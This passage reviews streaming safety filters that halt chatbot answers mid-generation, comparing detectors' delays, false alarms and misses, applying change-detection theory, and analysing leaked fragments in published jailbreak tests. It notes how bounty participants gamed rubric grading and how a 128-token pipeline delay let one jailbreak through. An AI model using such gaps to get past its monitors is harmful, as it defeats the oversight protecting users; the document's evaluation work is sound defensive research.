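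*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) provides the most informative comparison so far, testing three filters on the same 813 answers with the same limits on false alarms. The paper's own filter, ToRA, runs alongside the guarded model and shares most of its weights, with small trained additions in the upper half of the layers. The other two are SingProbe and the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

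For each filter, they chose one threshold that flagged at most 5% of 1,703 safe answers and a stricter one that flagged at most 1%. They call these limits false-alarm budgets. They also counted false alarms on a separate set of safe answers from BeaverTails. ToRA's numbers are averages over three training runs, so one of its median delays is a fraction.

| Budget | Filter | Unsafe answers detected | Exact hits | Median delay in tokens | False alarms on separate safe answers |
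|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 77.1% | 7 | 8.6% |
| 5% | SingProbe | 71.8% | 61.5% | 7 | 4.8% |
| 5% | ToRA | 83.6% | 75.6% | 5 | 8.3% |
| 1% | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 61.0% | 43.3% | 17 | 1.9% |
| 1% | SingProbe | 48.5% | 37.0% | 12 | 1.3% |
| 1% | ToRA | 59.5% | 50.2% | 8.3 | 1.8% |

ToRA has the shortest median delay at both budgets, and its lead is larger at the stricter one. Qwen3Guard-Stream detects slightly more unsafe answers, but at the 1% budget ToRA has more exact hits, meaning flags that fall in the right sentence.

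Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that some of ToRA's lead in speed may come from the rules for when each filter fires. Qwen3Guard-Stream needed two suspicious tokens in a row, while ToRA needed only one score above the threshold. Qwen3Guard-Stream also supplied the harm onsets in ToRA's training data. Each onset was the first token of a suspicious pair, so ToRA's target came one token before Qwen3Guard-Stream could fire.

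Short delays could also occur because the filter reacts to the question. Zibakhsh and colleagues offer some evidence against this. The median of ToRA's highest score in each answer rose from 0.002 before the unsafe passage to 0.984 after its onset, so in a typical answer the filter did not flag anything before the marked sentence. The median does not rule out early flags in a minority of answers, and the harmless text before the onset may be very short in many of them.

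Another limitation of the median delay is that it can leave out the answers a filter misses. At the 1% budget, SingProbe detected only 48.5% of the unsafe answers, so its median delay of 12 tokens must cover only those it caught. Over all 813 answers, the median outcome is that SingProbe never stops the answer.

The budgets transferred unevenly to new text. At the 5% budget, ToRA and Qwen3Guard-Stream each flagged more than 8% of the separate safe answers, while SingProbe flagged only 4.8%. SingProbe was effectively running at a stricter setting, and a looser threshold would have raised its detection rate. The ranking reverses on SingStreamBench, the benchmark from SingProbe's own makers, where SingProbe's answer-level AUC is 0.986, against 0.945 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 0.928 for ToRA. Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the same language model labelled both that benchmark and SingProbe's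 training data.

Results can differ even with the same filter family, dataset and measure. On the 813 answers, Qwen3Guard-Stream has nearly 86% exact hits in its developers' report and 77.1% in the comparison with ToRA at a 5% budget. The comparison used the smallest version and a recalibrated threshold. Either change could explain the gap, as could a difference in how the two teams counted missed answers.

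False-alarm rates vary even more. *PGuard* reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 0.12% of answers from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and 1.94% of answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Yu and colleagues found that it flagged 10.8% of safe answers in BeaverTails and 15.3% in Safe-RLHF. These two sets contain many safe answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and some of their "safe" labels are debatable. SCM's rate also varied, from 2.3% on its own test set to 9.1% on WildChat. A claim such as "5 tokens at a 5% false-alarm rate" therefore applies only to the collection of harmless text used to measure it.

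### Tests on the guarded model's own answers

All the timing results so far come from replays, in which the filter reads stored answers token by token. The filter receives the same sequence it would have received live, so a replay is a fair test of when it would have triggered on that text. But the stored answers may have come from an older model, or from several models with different writing styles, and the filter may perform differently on the style of the model it guards.

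In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark by putting questions from four safety datasets to ten open models, five of which also accept images. A language model labelled each of the 268,000 question-answer pairs. Their filter, also called Kelp, then read the activations of the model that had written each answer. The researchers calculated a whole-answer score, which used only the filter's verdict at the last token, and a streaming score, which counted an answer as flagged if the filter judged any token harmful.

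Kelp reached an F1 of 0.846 on whole answers and 0.833 in streaming when guarding Qwen3-8B on questions from WildGuard. The small gap means checking at every token caused few extra mistakes. The scores do not measure how early Kelp flagged harmful answers, because a flag at the last token counts the same as one at the first.

In another test, Li, Wu and colleagues measured the share of harmful answers with and without each defence. The share was 16.5% without a defence, 3.1% when Kelp classified answers at the last token, and 2.0% when it used the streaming rule. If the filter is responsible for the whole reduction, it caught about 81% of the harmful answers at the last token and about 88% with the streaming rule.

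The 2.0% is a useful measure of misses, but it leaves out any harmful text that appeared before a successful stop. Whenever Kelp flagged an answer, the researchers replaced the entire answer with a refusal, whereas in a live stream the user would keep whatever had appeared before the halt. The test reflects wrongful stops only indirectly, through a general helpfulness score on a scale of 1 to 10, which fell from 7.74 to 7.66.

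Kelp's training also encourages a delay of about ten tokens when an answer is harmful from its first word. Li, Wu and colleagues had labels only for whole answers, so they taught the filter to treat the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and to give the last ten the answer's label. For the tokens in between, they penalized abrupt changes in score. They assumed that harmful answers start harmlessly and turn harmful later.

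That training method nevertheless greatly improved Kelp's streaming performance. A version with the same architecture and ordinary whole-answer training had almost the same F1 as Kelp on whole answers (0.843), but only 0.509 in streaming.

ToRA and SentGuard give similar results. When Zibakhsh and colleagues trained ToRA with labels only at the ends of texts, it detected 19.9% of unsafe answers during streaming, with false alarms limited to 5%. Training with labels at 128 positions inside each answer let it recognise harm in unfinished text, and it detected 83.5%. Its F1 on whole answers was near 81.5% in both cases. A separate pilot used positions inside the answer but left out the onsets, the points where harm begins, which Qwen3Guard-Stream had supplied. The filter then detected 85.0% of unsafe answers, but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5, because the onsets had taught it to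 recognise harm promptly.

When Yu and colleagues added partial answers to SentGuard's training, detection within two sentences on WildGuardTest rose from 61% to 89%, and the average position of the first detected sentence fell from 8.9 to 2.6. Replacing the underlying model with others of 3 to 30 billion parameters changed the two-sentence detection rate on StreamSafe by only 0.2 percentage points. Labels seem to matter much more than model size for how early the filter detects harm. However, StreamSafe's test and training labels came from the same process, so all of the models may have learned the same labelling habits.

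The results on the guarded model's own answers are also a reason for caution about replays. Li, Wu and colleagues trained Kelp on answers from one model and tested it on answers from another. For Qwen3-8B, training on answers from the closely related Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as training on its own answers. Training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers worked noticeably worse, especially on streaming scores. The researchers suggest that models differ in how they refuse and in how they divide words into tokens, which changes how evidence of harm builds up. If they are right, a delay measured on one model's answers may underestimate the delay on another's.

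### When the filter never acts

Delay describes only the answers that a filter catches. To find the average exposure over all harmful answers, one has to include the misses. Let r be the share of harmful answers that the filter catches, d the average number of harmful tokens the user receives in a caught answer, and L the number of harmful tokens in an answer that nobody stops. Then

average exposure = r × d + (1 − r) × L.

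In a hypothetical set of harmful answers with 200 harmful tokens each, filter A catches 60% and stops each of those after 3 harmful tokens. Filter B catches 95% but stops each one only after 12.

| Filter | From caught answers | From missed answers | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.40 × 200 = 80 | 81.8 tokens |
| B | 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 21.4 tokens |

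Filter A reacts four times as fast as filter B but exposes almost four times as much harmful text. Making A instantaneous would reduce exposure by only 1.8 tokens per answer, slightly less than the 1.97 tokens from catching one more answer in every hundred. Filter B could take about 75 tokens to react and still expose no more than A on average.

The balance changes if the harmful passage is short. With 20 harmful tokens per answer, A exposes 9.8 tokens on average and B exposes 12.4. They expose the same number when the passage is about 27 tokens long. Speed matters most when the dangerous part is a single line, such as a password or one key quantity, while catching more answers matters most for long procedures.

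The same arithmetic extends to the comparison with ToRA under some strong simplifying assumptions: every unsafe answer has 200 harmful tokens, each caught answer exposes as many tokens as the filter's median delay, and nothing leaks after the flag. At the 5% budget, Qwen3Guard-Stream would then expose an average of 36.5 harmful tokens per unsafe answer, ToRA 37.0 and SingProbe 61.4. ToRA's median delay is two tokens shorter than Qwen3Guard-Stream's, but it misses about one more unsafe answer in every hundred, which cancels the advantage.

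At the 1% budget, the averages rise to 85.9 tokens for ToRA, 88.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 108.8 for SingProbe. Almost all of the increase comes from misses. For ToRA, the contribution from caught answers rises from 4.2 tokens at the looser budget to 4.9 at the stricter one, while the contribution from missed answers rises from 32.8 to 81. The median delay barely reflects this increase, rising from 5 tokens to 8.3.

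The average of 37 tokens also combines two very different outcomes. Under these assumptions, when ToRA filters the answers, about five in six users who get a harmful answer see 5 harmful tokens, and the rest see all 200.

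## Why stopping sooner has a cost

When Zibakhsh and colleagues lowered the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, all three filters they tested took longer to flag harmful answers and missed more of them. A filter that must rarely stop a harmless answer needs more evidence before it acts, so it has to wait for more text. Statisticians studied this trade-off long before chatbots, in problems such as detecting when a production line starts making faulty parts. Their results give a rough estimate of the shortest delay any detection rule can achieve.

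### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a filter marks each token as suspicious or not. It marks 10% of the tokens in harmless text and 50% of those in harmful text (both numbers are invented). A single mark proves little. The log-likelihood ratio measures how much it proves:

ln [ P(reading, if the text is harmful) / P(reading, if the text is harmless) ].

A suspicious token scores ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.61 nats, and an unmarked token scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 nats. If the readings are independent, the evidence from several tokens is the sum of their scores.

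The statistician E. S. Page published a test based on such sums in 1954. It is known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The test keeps a running total S, which starts at zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log-likelihood ratio of token t),

and it signals a change once S reaches a threshold h. Here is the total over eight tokens:

| Token | Suspicious? | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | −0.59 | 0 |
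| 2 | no | −0.59 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 4 | no | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 5 | no | −0.59 | 0.43 |
| 6 | yes | +1.61 | 2.04 |
| 7 | yes | +1.61 | 3.65 |
| 8 | yes | +1.61 | 5.26 |

The stray mark at token 3 fades over the next two tokens, while the run from token 6 builds up. With h = 5, the filter would flag the answer at token 8.

The floor at zero prevents a long stretch of harmless text from delaying detection. Harmless text scores −0.37 nats per token on average, so without the floor, 300 tokens of baking history would lower the total to about −110. A harmful recipe that followed would gain 0.51 nats per token on average and need about 216 tokens to bring the total back to zero. Averaging scores over the whole answer causes a similar delay.

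CUSUM also uses the evidence more efficiently than a rule that waits for an unbroken run of suspicious tokens. With these readings, a rule that requires six in a row raises a false alarm about once every 1.1 million harmless tokens. In harmful text, where each token has an even chance of being marked suspicious, that rule needs 126 tokens on average. CUSUM can flag the harm after about 27 tokens with the same false-alarm rate, because an unmarked token lowers its score by 0.59 nats instead of erasing all the earlier evidence.

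### The shortest possible delay

A higher threshold, h, makes false alarms rarer. Starting from any token, the chance that harmless text ever builds up h nats of misleading evidence is at most e^−h, so false alarms are at least e^h tokens apart on average. The threshold of 5 in the table guarantees an average gap of only about 148 tokens, far too few for a chatbot. Guaranteeing an average gap of a million tokens takes h = ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats.

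In 1971 Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, proved that no other rule can do much better. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace much of his early work on detecting changes to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Let γ be the mean number of tokens between false alarms, and let D(P₁‖P₀) be the average log-likelihood ratio of a token in harmful text, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Then

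smallest worst-case average delay ≈ ln γ / D(P₁‖P₀),

and the approximation improves as γ grows. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains what "worst-case" means here: the average delay after the least helpful possible text before the change. For CUSUM the least helpful text leaves the total at zero when the harm begins, since any leftover suspicion would only bring the flag forward. Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches the limit when false alarms are very rare. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a later proof that it is exactly optimal, in Lorden's sense, at every false-alarm limit.

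With one false alarm per million tokens and 0.5 nats of evidence per token, the shortest average delay is ln(1,000,000)/0.5, or about 28 tokens. With 0.05 nats per token, it is about 276 tokens.

| Mean tokens between false alarms | Delay at 0.5 nats per token | Delay at 0.05 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 | 184 |
| 100,000 | 23 | 230 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | 276 |
| 10,000,000 | 32 | 322 |

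Making false alarms ten times rarer always requires 2.3 more nats of evidence, which is about five tokens when the evidence is strong and 46 when it is weak. Halving the evidence per token doubles the delay. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) makes the same point about markets, where faint changes take much longer to detect than stark ones. For a streaming filter, a blunt recipe is a stark change, while an answer that stays close to ordinary food chemistry is a faint one. At 0.05 nats per token, the faint answer may be finished before any rule with a tolerable false-alarm rate could catch it.

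### Where text departs from the theory

The formula assumes that each token gives independent evidence, but neighbouring scores overlap too much for that. A filter that seems to gain 0.5 nats per token may therefore be gaining far less. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the result can still hold without independence if the average log-likelihood ratio converges to a constant over a long stream, but many answers are too short for this to help much.

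It also assumes that we know what harmless and harmful readings look like. A filter has to learn both from examples, and harmful text covers many subjects and styles. If the scores are wrong for a particular answer, CUSUM adds up those errors along with the evidence.

*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) restates Lorden's problem, which treats the onset as fixed but unknown, with no prior probability of where it lies. A chatbot's filter has more information, because the question and the opening of an answer often hint at what is coming. The filter can use those hints to act sooner than the formula allows, even before the onset, but it will then also stop harmless answers to the same questions, as the matched pairs showed earlier.

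Finally, the theory assumes a single change, after which every token is drawn from the harmful distribution. Real answers move between harmless and harmful text, and a dangerous passage may be only one line long. So the 28-token figure is a guide to how delay grows, not the minimum for any particular answer.

### How close a real detector came

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured the gap between theory and practice on a related problem, flagging the point where a model starts to state things that its source documents don't support. The test set had 2,700 generated texts, 943 of them with at least one such passage, and each token came with 33 measurements. Itkin estimated that these measurements carried about 3.5 nats of information per token, so the shortest detection delay would be about 1.3 tokens with one false alarm per 100 tokens.

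The fastest detector, a small recurrent network whose scores fed a CUSUM test, took 11.5 tokens on average but caught only 24% of onsets. Counting each miss as a delay to the end of the text raised the detectors' average delays to between 56 and 66 tokens.

Part of the gap arises because the network compressed the 33 measurements into one number per token, which carried only about 0.78 nats. At that rate the formula gives 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to the short time scale, over which the scores were so strongly correlated from token to token that the usual long-run formulas didn't apply. The standard correction for correlation made the prediction much worse, raising it to about 126 tokens.

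Itkin also compared improving the score with improving how scores are added up. A simple linear score with a plain threshold took 30.8 tokens. Replacing it with a nonlinear score saved 12.9 tokens, and putting that score through CUSUM saved another 4.5. For a developer with limited time, this favours work on the classifier over work on the decision rule. But improving the score was hard. Rescaling cannot change the information in it, and neither a new training objective nor extra measurements helped, even though the measurements demonstrably carried new information.

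In the same experiment, allowing fewer false alarms delayed detection. The network with CUSUM took an average of 9.0 tokens to catch an onset at one false alarm per 50 tokens, 11.5 at one per 100 and 13.3 at one per 200. Each figure averages over a different set of caught onsets, so the differences between them are approximate.

These results concern unsupported claims, and harmful instructions may be easier or harder to recognise. The setting was also much too loose for a chatbot, because at one false alarm per 100 tokens, about 70% of harmless 120-token answers would contain at least one if false alarms were independent. Cutting the rate to one per million tokens would triple the delay, according to the formula. The unsupported passages lasted only about 11 tokens on average, so a stricter rule would probably have missed many of them.

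### False alarms over a whole answer

A filter with a low false-alarm rate per token can still stop many harmless answers, because it can misfire on any token. If each token has an independent chance p of setting off a false alarm, the filter stops a harmless answer of n tokens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| False alarms per token | 200-token answer | 1,000-token answer | 5,000-token answer |
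|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 tokens, someone who receives twenty harmless answers of 1,000 tokens has about an 18% chance of having at least one wrongly stopped. A service that produced a million such answers a day would wrongly stop about 10,000 of them. Cutting that to 1,000 would require another 2.3 nats of evidence, as in the earlier table, so each harmful answer would leak five more tokens if the evidence is strong and 46 more if it is weak.

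Itkin points out that, for texts of about 120 tokens, a false-alarm limit of 1% per text is roughly a hundred times stricter than a limit of 1% per token. Papers therefore need to state whether a false-alarm rate is per token or per answer.

False alarms cluster on certain subjects. Lenin and colleagues give the examples of a nurse asking about overdose thresholds and a historian asking about chemical attacks in the First World War. If one answer in ten deals with medicine, security or weapons history, an overall false-alarm rate of 1% could mean a rate of about 9% for those answers and 0.1% for the rest. The people most likely to lose an answer would then be those with professional reasons to ask.

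### Rules that never subtract

In CUSUM, harmless text lowers the suspicion raised by earlier text. Many filters use simpler rules in which suspicion can only grow, such as SCM's delay-k rule. For this rule, Li and colleagues measured the trade-off given earlier, in which precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91 as k increased.

Precision depends on the share of harmful answers in the test, which is about 44% in FineHarm. At that share, the reported figures mean that the change in k cuts wrongful stops from about 15% of harmless answers to about 1.5% and raises misses from 1% of harmful answers to 9%. Precision would be far lower on ordinary traffic. If one answer in a thousand were harmful, the strict setting's precision would fall from 0.98 to about 0.06, and it would stop about 16 harmless answers for every harmful one, compared with about 150 at the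 loose setting.

A higher k also makes the filter stop later on the answers it does catch. In FineHarm's harmful answers, about one word in three counts as harmful, rising to about seven in ten within the harmful sentences. Going from k = 1 to k = 10 therefore delays the stop by roughly 13 words if the harmful sentences come together and 27 if they are spread out. Li and colleagues found that the best balance lay below k = 10, and they add that operators need to limit how many harmful terms users see.

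Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, add up evidence as a cumulative risk. Their detector reads the guarded model's internal activations and gives each token a hazard q between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that this token is the one that settles the matter. The risk after t tokens is

R_t = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_t).

Three tokens with a hazard of 0.2 each bring the risk to 0.49, and a fourth brings it to 0.59, past the stopping threshold of 0.5. Several moderate signals can therefore stop an answer that no single token would have stopped. But the risk can never fall. If every token in a harmless answer had a hazard of just 0.0005, the risk would pass 0.5 at about token 1,386, so the detector has to learn to keep its hazards extremely low over long stretches of harmless text.

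Garg and colleagues tested the cumulative detector on answers from three models to questions from two datasets, and compared it with their own version of Kelp. The cumulative detector had a lower false-alarm rate in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The widest gap was for Llama-3.1-8B on the S-Eval dataset, where its rate was 2.7% and Kelp's was 12.2%. Kelp flagged harmful answers earlier in some cases.

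In the sixth combination, InternLM3-8B on WildGuard, the cumulative detector caught more of the harmful answers than Kelp (87.0% against 82.4%), but its median flag came later, 17.0% of the way through the answer against 10.8%. It also had more false alarms (8.1% against 6.7%).

Some of the Kelp results differ from those in the original paper, possibly because that paper doesn't match its published code. The detector also learned only from whole-answer labels, and Garg and colleagues caution that the moment the risk crosses the threshold doesn't mark the onset of harmful content, so the experiment cannot measure detection delay.

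On S-Eval, both detectors made most of their false alarms in the longest fifth of the answers. Kelp doesn't accumulate risk, so its false alarms may be concentrated there just because a longer answer gives it more chances to misfire. For the cumulative detector, slow growth in the risk could also contribute.

### Holding text back

A hold-back buffer gives the filter more time before the user sees the text. With a buffer of B tokens, the display runs B tokens behind the model. When the filter flags an answer, the system throws away whatever is in the buffer. If D harmful tokens would have reached the user without a buffer, the visible leak becomes

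max(0, D − B).

At 50 tokens a second, a 30-token buffer makes the user wait an extra 0.6 seconds for the first word, after which the text appears at its usual pace. The table uses the delays from the worked example and ignores any pipeline delay.

| Buffer | Extra wait for the first word | Leak if D = 28 | Leak if D = 276 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 28 | 276 |
| 30 tokens | 0.6 seconds | 0 | 246 |
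| 100 tokens | 2 seconds | 0 | 176 |
| 300 tokens | 6 seconds | 0 | 0 |

A buffer adds little delay when the evidence of harm is strong, but when the evidence is weak, users wait almost as long as it takes to generate a short answer in full. An answer shorter than the buffer is not streamed at all.

An average delay is a poor basis for choosing the size of a buffer. If five harmful answers have delays of 5, 10, 10, 15 and 60 tokens, the average is 20, but a 20-token buffer still lets through 40 tokens of the last answer. A median is even less useful because it doesn't reflect how slow the slowest cases are. Most published timing results are averages and medians, so an operator would have to measure the slow cases separately.

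With SentGuard's sentence buffer, the model writes the next sentence while the filter checks the current one. Yu and colleagues estimated how much time this saves by replaying stored answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds for each check. Pausing the model during every check added 576 milliseconds per answer. Running the checks while the model wrote added only 36 milliseconds, for the final check, at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model finished writing each chunk slightly before the filter finished checking the previous one, and the added time rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

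Those figures measure when the answer finishes and leave out the wait for the first sentence, which the user notices most. At 50 tokens a second, a 10-token chunk takes 0.2 seconds and an ordinary 25-token sentence takes half a second. In return for this wait, the user sees nothing harmful if the filter flags the sentence in which the harm begins. If it flags the next sentence instead, the user has already received the first harmful sentence.

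NVIDIA's sample configuration uses 200-token chunks. At the same speed, holding back each chunk until it had been checked would keep the user waiting at least four seconds, which helps explain why the sample turns on "stream_first".

Lenin and colleagues recommend "a short buffer" for operators who cannot accept any leak on the most severe policies. The advice is sensible but harder to follow than it sounds, because HaloGuard 2.0 gives one probability of harm and doesn't identify which policy an answer violates. They list that feature as future work. An operator who wanted to buffer only answers about chemical weapons, for example, would need another classifier to pick them out. A classifier that judged only the question would miss conversations that drift into the subject later. Buffering every answer avoids this problem but makes every user wait briefly.

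### Why a buffer does nothing for misses

If the filter never flags an answer, the buffered text still reaches the user, a little later. In the earlier comparison, filter A caught 60% of harmful answers after 3 tokens, and filter B caught 95% after 12. A 12-token buffer lowers the average exposure from 81.8 tokens to 80 for A and from 21.4 to 10 for B. A longer buffer would not lower either figure further.

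Real filters still leak many harmful tokens through the answers they miss. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 missed 19.5% of harmful answers across six English benchmarks and 30.1% on WildGuardTest. If each harmful answer contained 200 harmful tokens, the misses alone would expose an average of 39 and 60 tokens per harmful answer, respectively.

A buffer can reduce misses indirectly if the operator uses the extra time for a better check. A larger classifier could review doubtful passages before they appear, or the filter could judge each sentence together with the next one. Either would improve the evidence, which matters far more in Lorden's formula than a small change in the false-alarm limit.

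### Withdrawal after display

Some systems show the text at once and remove it if it fails a later check. The first word still appears quickly, and the classifier can judge the complete answer, which is easier than judging a partial one.

By the time a final check withdraws a response, the reader has been exposed to as much of it as if the system had never acted. At 50 tokens a second, the beginning of a 1,000-token recipe has been on the screen for 20 seconds when the check starts. Someone reading four words a second has read about 80 words, and anyone who copied the text or recorded the stream has all of it. Withdrawal can still protect a reader who came across the material by accident and doesn't want to keep it, but it does little to stop someone who set out to get the recipe.

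A wrongful withdrawal is also more annoying than a wrongful halt, because it removes text the user was already reading. The application has to delete that text. NVIDIA's toolkit, for example, sends an error message in the stream when a check fails. If the application responds only by not printing new text, everything already on the screen stays there.

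## What the released text reveals

Exposure is measured in tokens, but some tokens reveal far more than others. Thirty tokens of a forbidden recipe could be remarks about fresh eggs or a full list of quantities. The leaked information is what the user learns from the released text, so measuring it requires reading that text as well as counting its tokens.

This invented answer starts the forbidden recipe in its first sentence: "Begin with the eggs, which should be fresh and at room temperature, because cold eggs trap less air and the cake will come out flat and rather heavy. Whisk four of them with 120 grams of sugar for eight minutes, fold in 120 grams of flour, and bake at 180 degrees for 25 minutes."

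Suppose the policy treats all of this as harmful and each word or number is one token. A rubric (a checklist of the details in a complete answer) might give one point each for the egg temperature, number of eggs, weight of sugar, whisking time, folding, weight of flour, tin size, oven temperature and baking time.

| Last word the user receives | Exposure | Details added since the row above | Rubric score |
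|---|---|---|---|
| "heavy" | 28 tokens | egg temperature | 1 of 9 |
| "flour" | 46 tokens | number of eggs, sugar, whisking time, folding, flour | 6 of 9 |
| "minutes", at the end | 54 tokens | oven temperature, baking time | 8 of 9 |

The exposure rises by about two-thirds between the first cut and the second, while the score rises sixfold. A filter can also halt sooner without withholding any more details. The egg temperature is complete at token 12 and the next detail comes at token 30, so halting at token 12 instead of token 28 more than halves the exposure but leaves the score at 1.

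### How a rubric scores an answer

Sharma and colleagues generated their rubrics automatically. They began with five answers to each forbidden question from a "helpful-only" model, one trained to help but not to refuse. A language model then listed the key details in each answer and grouped those that served the same purpose. In a cake rubric, "baking powder" and "self-raising flour" might form one group, since either makes the cake rise. Its instructions excluded words from the question, common knowledge and most safety advice. They also required separate items for different kinds of measurement, such as oven temperature and baking time.

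Another prompt merged the five lists into one rubric and dropped most details that appeared in only one or two answers. A typical answer contained 8 to 18 groups, or topics.

To grade a suspect answer, a language model first converts any coded or disguised text into plain English. A model then uses a second prompt to mark each topic as present or absent. An answer gets the point for a topic if it contains at least one matching detail, and further matches add nothing.

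The pass mark depends on α, the average number of rubric topics that the unrestricted model's own answers cover. Those answers usually cover about two-thirds of the rubric, because the five samples differ from one another. Sharma and colleagues used two pass marks:

- ⌈α/2⌉ topics in their bug bounty, a programme that paid outside testers to find jailbreaks (the brackets mean rounding up);
- max(2, ⌈α/4⌉) topics in their automated tests, where another model also had to confirm that the text answered the question.

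If unrestricted answers averaged 6 points on the nine-point cake rubric, the pass marks would be 3 and 2. The 28-token fragment fails both. The 46-token fragment passes the first and would pass the second if the confirming model agreed. A threshold of "half the detail of an unrestricted model" can therefore require only a third of the rubric's points. Passing it does not establish whether that much detail would help anyone do harm.

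The results vary considerably with how much detail an answer needs to pass. The bounty set ten target questions. Nine reports answered more than six of them when answers needed half as much detail as the unrestricted model's, but no report answered more than five when answers needed the same level of detail.

### Where rubric scores mislead

Every topic is worth one point. In the cake rubric, egg temperature counts as much as the weight of flour, even though only the flour weight is essential to the cook. A fragment containing only the one detail a reader was missing would score 1 and fail.

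The grader also doesn't check whether the answer is correct. It looks for details that the unrestricted model tends to give, so a mistake the model makes consistently will earn a point. A correct but unusual method may earn nothing, because the merging step drops details that few samples share.

Jailbroken answers can be inaccurate because some jailbreaks make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions with and without two attacks that disguise the request and the answer. Its accuracy was 74.2% without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An answer obtained with such an attack could mention most of the expected topics and still get important facts wrong.

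Participants in the bounty learned to exploit the grading. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports relied on rewording the question until it was harmless and on drawing out very long answers that mentioned many rubric topics. One submission described a general procedure for a harmless-sounding task. It scored 8 of 12, compared with 10 for an unrestricted answer to the real question, but after reading it the researchers judged it less useful for causing harm.

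This bias inflates the scores of long, rambling answers. A fragment from an interrupted stream is short, so the more likely error is a low score for text that contains one important detail.

### Harmful fragments in 10,000 jailbreak attempts

An appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* tests whether a streaming filter acts before an answer has revealed too much. The test used the paper's improved filters, one for requests and one for answers, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons.

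Sharma and colleagues started with 10,000 full answers the guarded model had given to jailbreak attempts. The two filters together blocked 96.70% of the attempts. When an attempt had passed the request filter but been stopped by the answer filter, the researchers cut the answer at the first token whose score crossed the threshold. They then had a language model compare each fragment with an unrestricted model's answer to the same question.

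The judge rated 117 of the fragments as harmful. Sharma and colleagues divide this by all 10,000 attempts, which gives 1.17%, and conclude that most attempts fail before the user receives significant harmful information.

That denominator includes every attempt that the request filter blocked, even though those attempts produced no visible answer. It is right for measuring how often an attack ends in a harmful fragment. Judging the streaming filter's timing would require dividing by the number of answers it cut off, which the appendix does not give.

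| Answers cut by the streaming filter (hypothetical) | Share with a harmful fragment |
|---|---|
| 9,670, the most possible | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 11.7% |

Another experiment in the paper gives a hint about which row is closest. On a sample of prompts from the bounty, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's refusal training alone. Adding a request filter lowered this to 2%, and adding an answer filter as well lowered it to 0.5%. The request filter therefore accounted for almost nine-tenths of the reduction. If its share was the same here, the streaming filter cut off about 1,070 answers, and roughly one in nine of them had already revealed something harmful. This is a rough guess, because the two experiments used different attacks and different filters.

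The filters let 330 of the 10,000 attempts through, though some of those answers were probably refusals or useless. Even if all 330 were harmful, the 117 late stops would make up about a quarter of the 447 harmful outcomes. Counting only the attempts blocked before any harmful fragment was released lowers the block rate from 96.70% to 95.53%.

The 10,000 attempts came from a collection of attacks that combined many kinds of disguise with just ten questions about chemical weapons, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number. The appendix has no breakdown of the 117 harmful fragments by question, and most could come from one or two questions whose answers give the important detail early. Sharma and colleagues had set their thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks in their collection as the limits on false alarms allowed. If the test reused those attempts, the result would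 look better than it should. The attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody was adjusting them to get more harmful text out before the filter stopped generation.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues report no check of its verdicts against human readers, and the appendix does not include the judge's instructions. For a similar comparison elsewhere in the paper, they asked a model whether a response covered a substantial portion of the reference answer at a similar level of detail. A judge with those instructions would probably not flag a fragment that contained only one crucial fact.

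*Beyond Truncation* (2026) shows that a model can be a poor judge of incomplete text. The study tested a method of shortening ordinary answers by leaving out sentences that seemed redundant. A close reading of 936 omissions found that 59.4% had lost content or damaged the text. A small language model used as a judge passed its control tests but rated about nine in ten of the damaging omissions as recoverable from the remaining text. It was barely better than chance at telling damaging omissions from acceptable ones. Neither the judge nor the task resembles those in Anthropic's test, so the error rate doesn't carry over, but the result is a good reason to have people read a sample of the fragments.

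In later work at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red teaming. They instead graded the complete answer and counted the defence as successful if the classifier flagged it at any point, which they acknowledge may underestimate how often attacks succeed. Their best activation-based classifier let about 1.4% of attacks succeed on this measure. If harmful fragments were as common in these exchanges as in the earlier test, the true figure would be about 2.6%.

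### Up to 128 tokens after a flag

Cutting each answer at the token that crossed the threshold assumes no pipeline delay. During the bug bounty, the implementation error mentioned earlier increased the delay to as many as 128 tokens. Sharma and colleagues found that this error explained the success of one reported jailbreak that at first seemed universal.

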